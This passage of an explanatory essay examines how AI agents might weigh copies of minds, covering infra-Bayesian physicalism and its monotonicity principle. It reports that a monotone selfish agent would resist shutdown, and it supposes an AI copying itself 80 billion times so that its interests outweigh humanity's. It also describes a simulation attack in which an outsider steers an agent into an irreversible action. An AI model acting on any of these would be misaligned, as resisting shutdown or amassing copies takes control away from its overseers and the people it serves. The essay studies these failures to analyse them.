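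| | Copies of one mind | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Full count | 10³⁰ | 10²⁹ |
| Counting once | 1 | 10²⁹ |
| **Half of each, no ceilings** | 5 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ |
| Full count, ceiling of 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Counting once, ceiling of 1 | almost 0 | 1 |
| **Half of each, with ceilings** | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Without ceilings, the agent makes copies because the full count involves much larger numbers. It would do so whenever the full count's share exceeded a tenth. With ceilings, that share would have to exceed about 53%. If variety took a thousand times as many resources as repetition, the threshold would be one in a thousand without ceilings and still about half with them.

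Ceilings therefore protect the agent against a rule that its designers consider unlikely but can't rule out. The designers still have to set the shares and decide what counts as the best achievable score. A mixture can also make instances of one agent disagree. In the copying game, instances that remember different histories make opposite bets.

### A theory that doesn't count runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a formal theory of agents that includes an answer about copies. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of the single one a Bayesian holds, and it judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. A physicalist agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the outputs of programs. Its *loss*, the quantity it tries to minimize, depends on which programs the universe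 runs and what they output.

To find out whether the universe runs a program, the agent predicts how the physical world would look if the program's output were 0 and how it would look if the output were 1. The probability that the universe is running the program is at least d, the *total variation distance* between the two predictions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If the world would look entirely different, d is 1 and the universe is certainly running the program, while if it would look the same, d is 0 and there is no sign that the program is running.

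For example, say a machine runs the program and lights a lamp if the output is 1, but a fault makes the lamp wrong 15% of the time. If the agent's hypothesis describes only the lamp, d is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. This is the 2r − 1 used earlier as the weight of an unreliable processor. With three such machines whose faults are independent, d rises to about 0.88, and it approaches 1 as more machines are added. If the lamps are never wrong, d is 1 whether there is one machine or eighty. More runs can make it more certain that the universe runs the program, but once that is certain, further runs have no effect.

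In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that the number of copies isn't well defined, because she sees no clear boundary between two servers and one server that computes every byte twice. She concludes that an agent with a given history either exists or doesn't. Copies that see different things are still distinct, because they run the program on different inputs. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a simulated tree or person has the same value as one at the base level, because value attaches to the computation regardless of the hardware.

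This resembles counting each experience once, which could make evidence useless in a universe where every experience occurs. Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that if a hypothesis implies that everything happens whatever the agent does, the choice of policy hardly changes the loss under that hypothesis. The agent's choice therefore usually depends on hypotheses that predict fewer copies.

The theory also leaves an agent's designers more freedom than Kosoy's remark suggests. An agent that wants diamonds can value a computation that simulates a physical world's history by how much diamond that history contains. Designers could also define the loss over whole histories of a society, so that a history with a hundred identical happy people has a lower loss than a history with one. Running the whole history a second time would still add nothing, but the designers would have had to choose a weight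 for each copy within it.

### No program can be bad to run

The theory's main drawback is its *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never increase the loss. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, it must treat having both experiences as at least as good as having either one alone, and having either one as at least as good as having neither.

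The principle follows because the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. However detailed its picture of the universe, a finer one might reveal more programs. Kosoy mentions the possibility of structures smaller than quantum fields that encode many suffering people. The agent also judges by the worst case. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, so nothing it did could help.

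A physicalist agent can still prefer one life to another. It could assign a loss of 10 to an empty universe, 9 to one with a single miserable life, 2 to one with a single happy life, and 2 to one with both. It would then replace the miserable life with the happy one. But if the only alternative were an empty universe, it would preserve the miserable life. Bostrom argued that copying a brain in pain makes things worse, but this agent can't count even the first such brain as worse than none.

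For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel propose a rule that sets the agent's loss equal to that of its best-off copy. If one copy has a pleasant life with a loss of 2 and a thousand others have painful lives with a loss of 9 each, the agent's loss is 2. They call this rule somewhat arbitrary, but any selfish agent that obeys monotonicity must treat its own death as the worst outcome and can never count an extra copy of itself as a harm. They note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down.

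Kosoy and Appel find this odd, because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that agents who prefer death to suffering may expect some kind of afterlife. They also consider the possibility that we should accept the principle, but find it the least plausible. They think an AI that obeyed the principle might still do roughly what its users want, going wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or when it created several disconnected worlds and some were bad. They warn that they may have overlooked other failures.

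*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier version and presents new definitions to remove it. These should allow an agent to want a miserable life not to run. The paper still treats a computation as existing if it occurs anywhere, in any way, so it gives no obvious reason to count a second run of the same misery.

### How a bad default fails

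An agent that counts every copy in full would build Dai's tiled universe if one mind gave the most value per unit of energy. It could understand that its designers disliked the result, but would regard their dislike as a failure to appreciate 10³⁰ happy lives. An agent that counts identical copies only once has the opposite fault of ignoring repeated suffering.

Self-copying is a danger if the agent counts its own interests along with everyone else's. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to every mind, including each of its own instances, and divides resources in proportion to weight. It starts as one instance among 8 billion people. If it runs 80 billion lockstep copies of itself, its interests outweigh humanity's by ten to one. The same copies would have a combined weight of about 283,000 under the square-root rule and 1 under counting once. Even an AI that doesn't seek power could do this,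 because if each instance enjoys its existence, counting every copy fully makes copying seem morally good.

An outsider can exploit the same weights by running copies of the agent. Suppose an action would reduce value at the base level by 10¹² units, and the outsider gives each simulated instance a reward worth 1 unit for taking it. An agent that counts each simulated instance fully will comply if there are more than 10¹² of them. It could adopt a policy of ignoring such rewards, which would leave the outsider with no reason to run the simulations. But if the simulated instances really receive the rewards, counting them fully gives the agent a reason to prefer the policy that brings more of them into existence.

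If an agent's weights are based on description length, an outsider might be able to influence it without running many simulations. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI called Kappa that treats itself as separate from the physical world. Each of its hypotheses therefore needs extra instructions, called *bridge rules*, that specify where in the world its observations come from. An agent called Mu, in some other possible universe, simulates Kappa's surroundings and designs the simulation so that the bridge rules for locating Kappa in it are very short. If they are 20 bits shorter than those for Kappa's real location, all else equal, Kappa will think it is about a million times likelier to be in the simulation. Mu then makes the simulation diverge from reality at a carefully chosen moment, so that Kappa takes an irreversible action in Mu's favour. This works only if Kappa understands Mu well enough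 to predict what it wants.

Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks are still possible against a physicalist agent, but they expect them to be weaker. The agent's hypotheses need no bridge rules, so a simulation can't gain a huge advantage by having shorter ones, and running it more often doesn't help the attacker. The agent also takes responsibility for a choice only if the universe ran the whole sequence of earlier choices that the agent remembers. Kosoy explains that without this condition the agent could never trust its memories, and so could never learn anything with certainty. The condition also means that manipulation takes more computation. An outsider who wanted to influence an agent with ten years of memories through one simulated hour would have to simulate all ten years, nearly 88,000 times as long.
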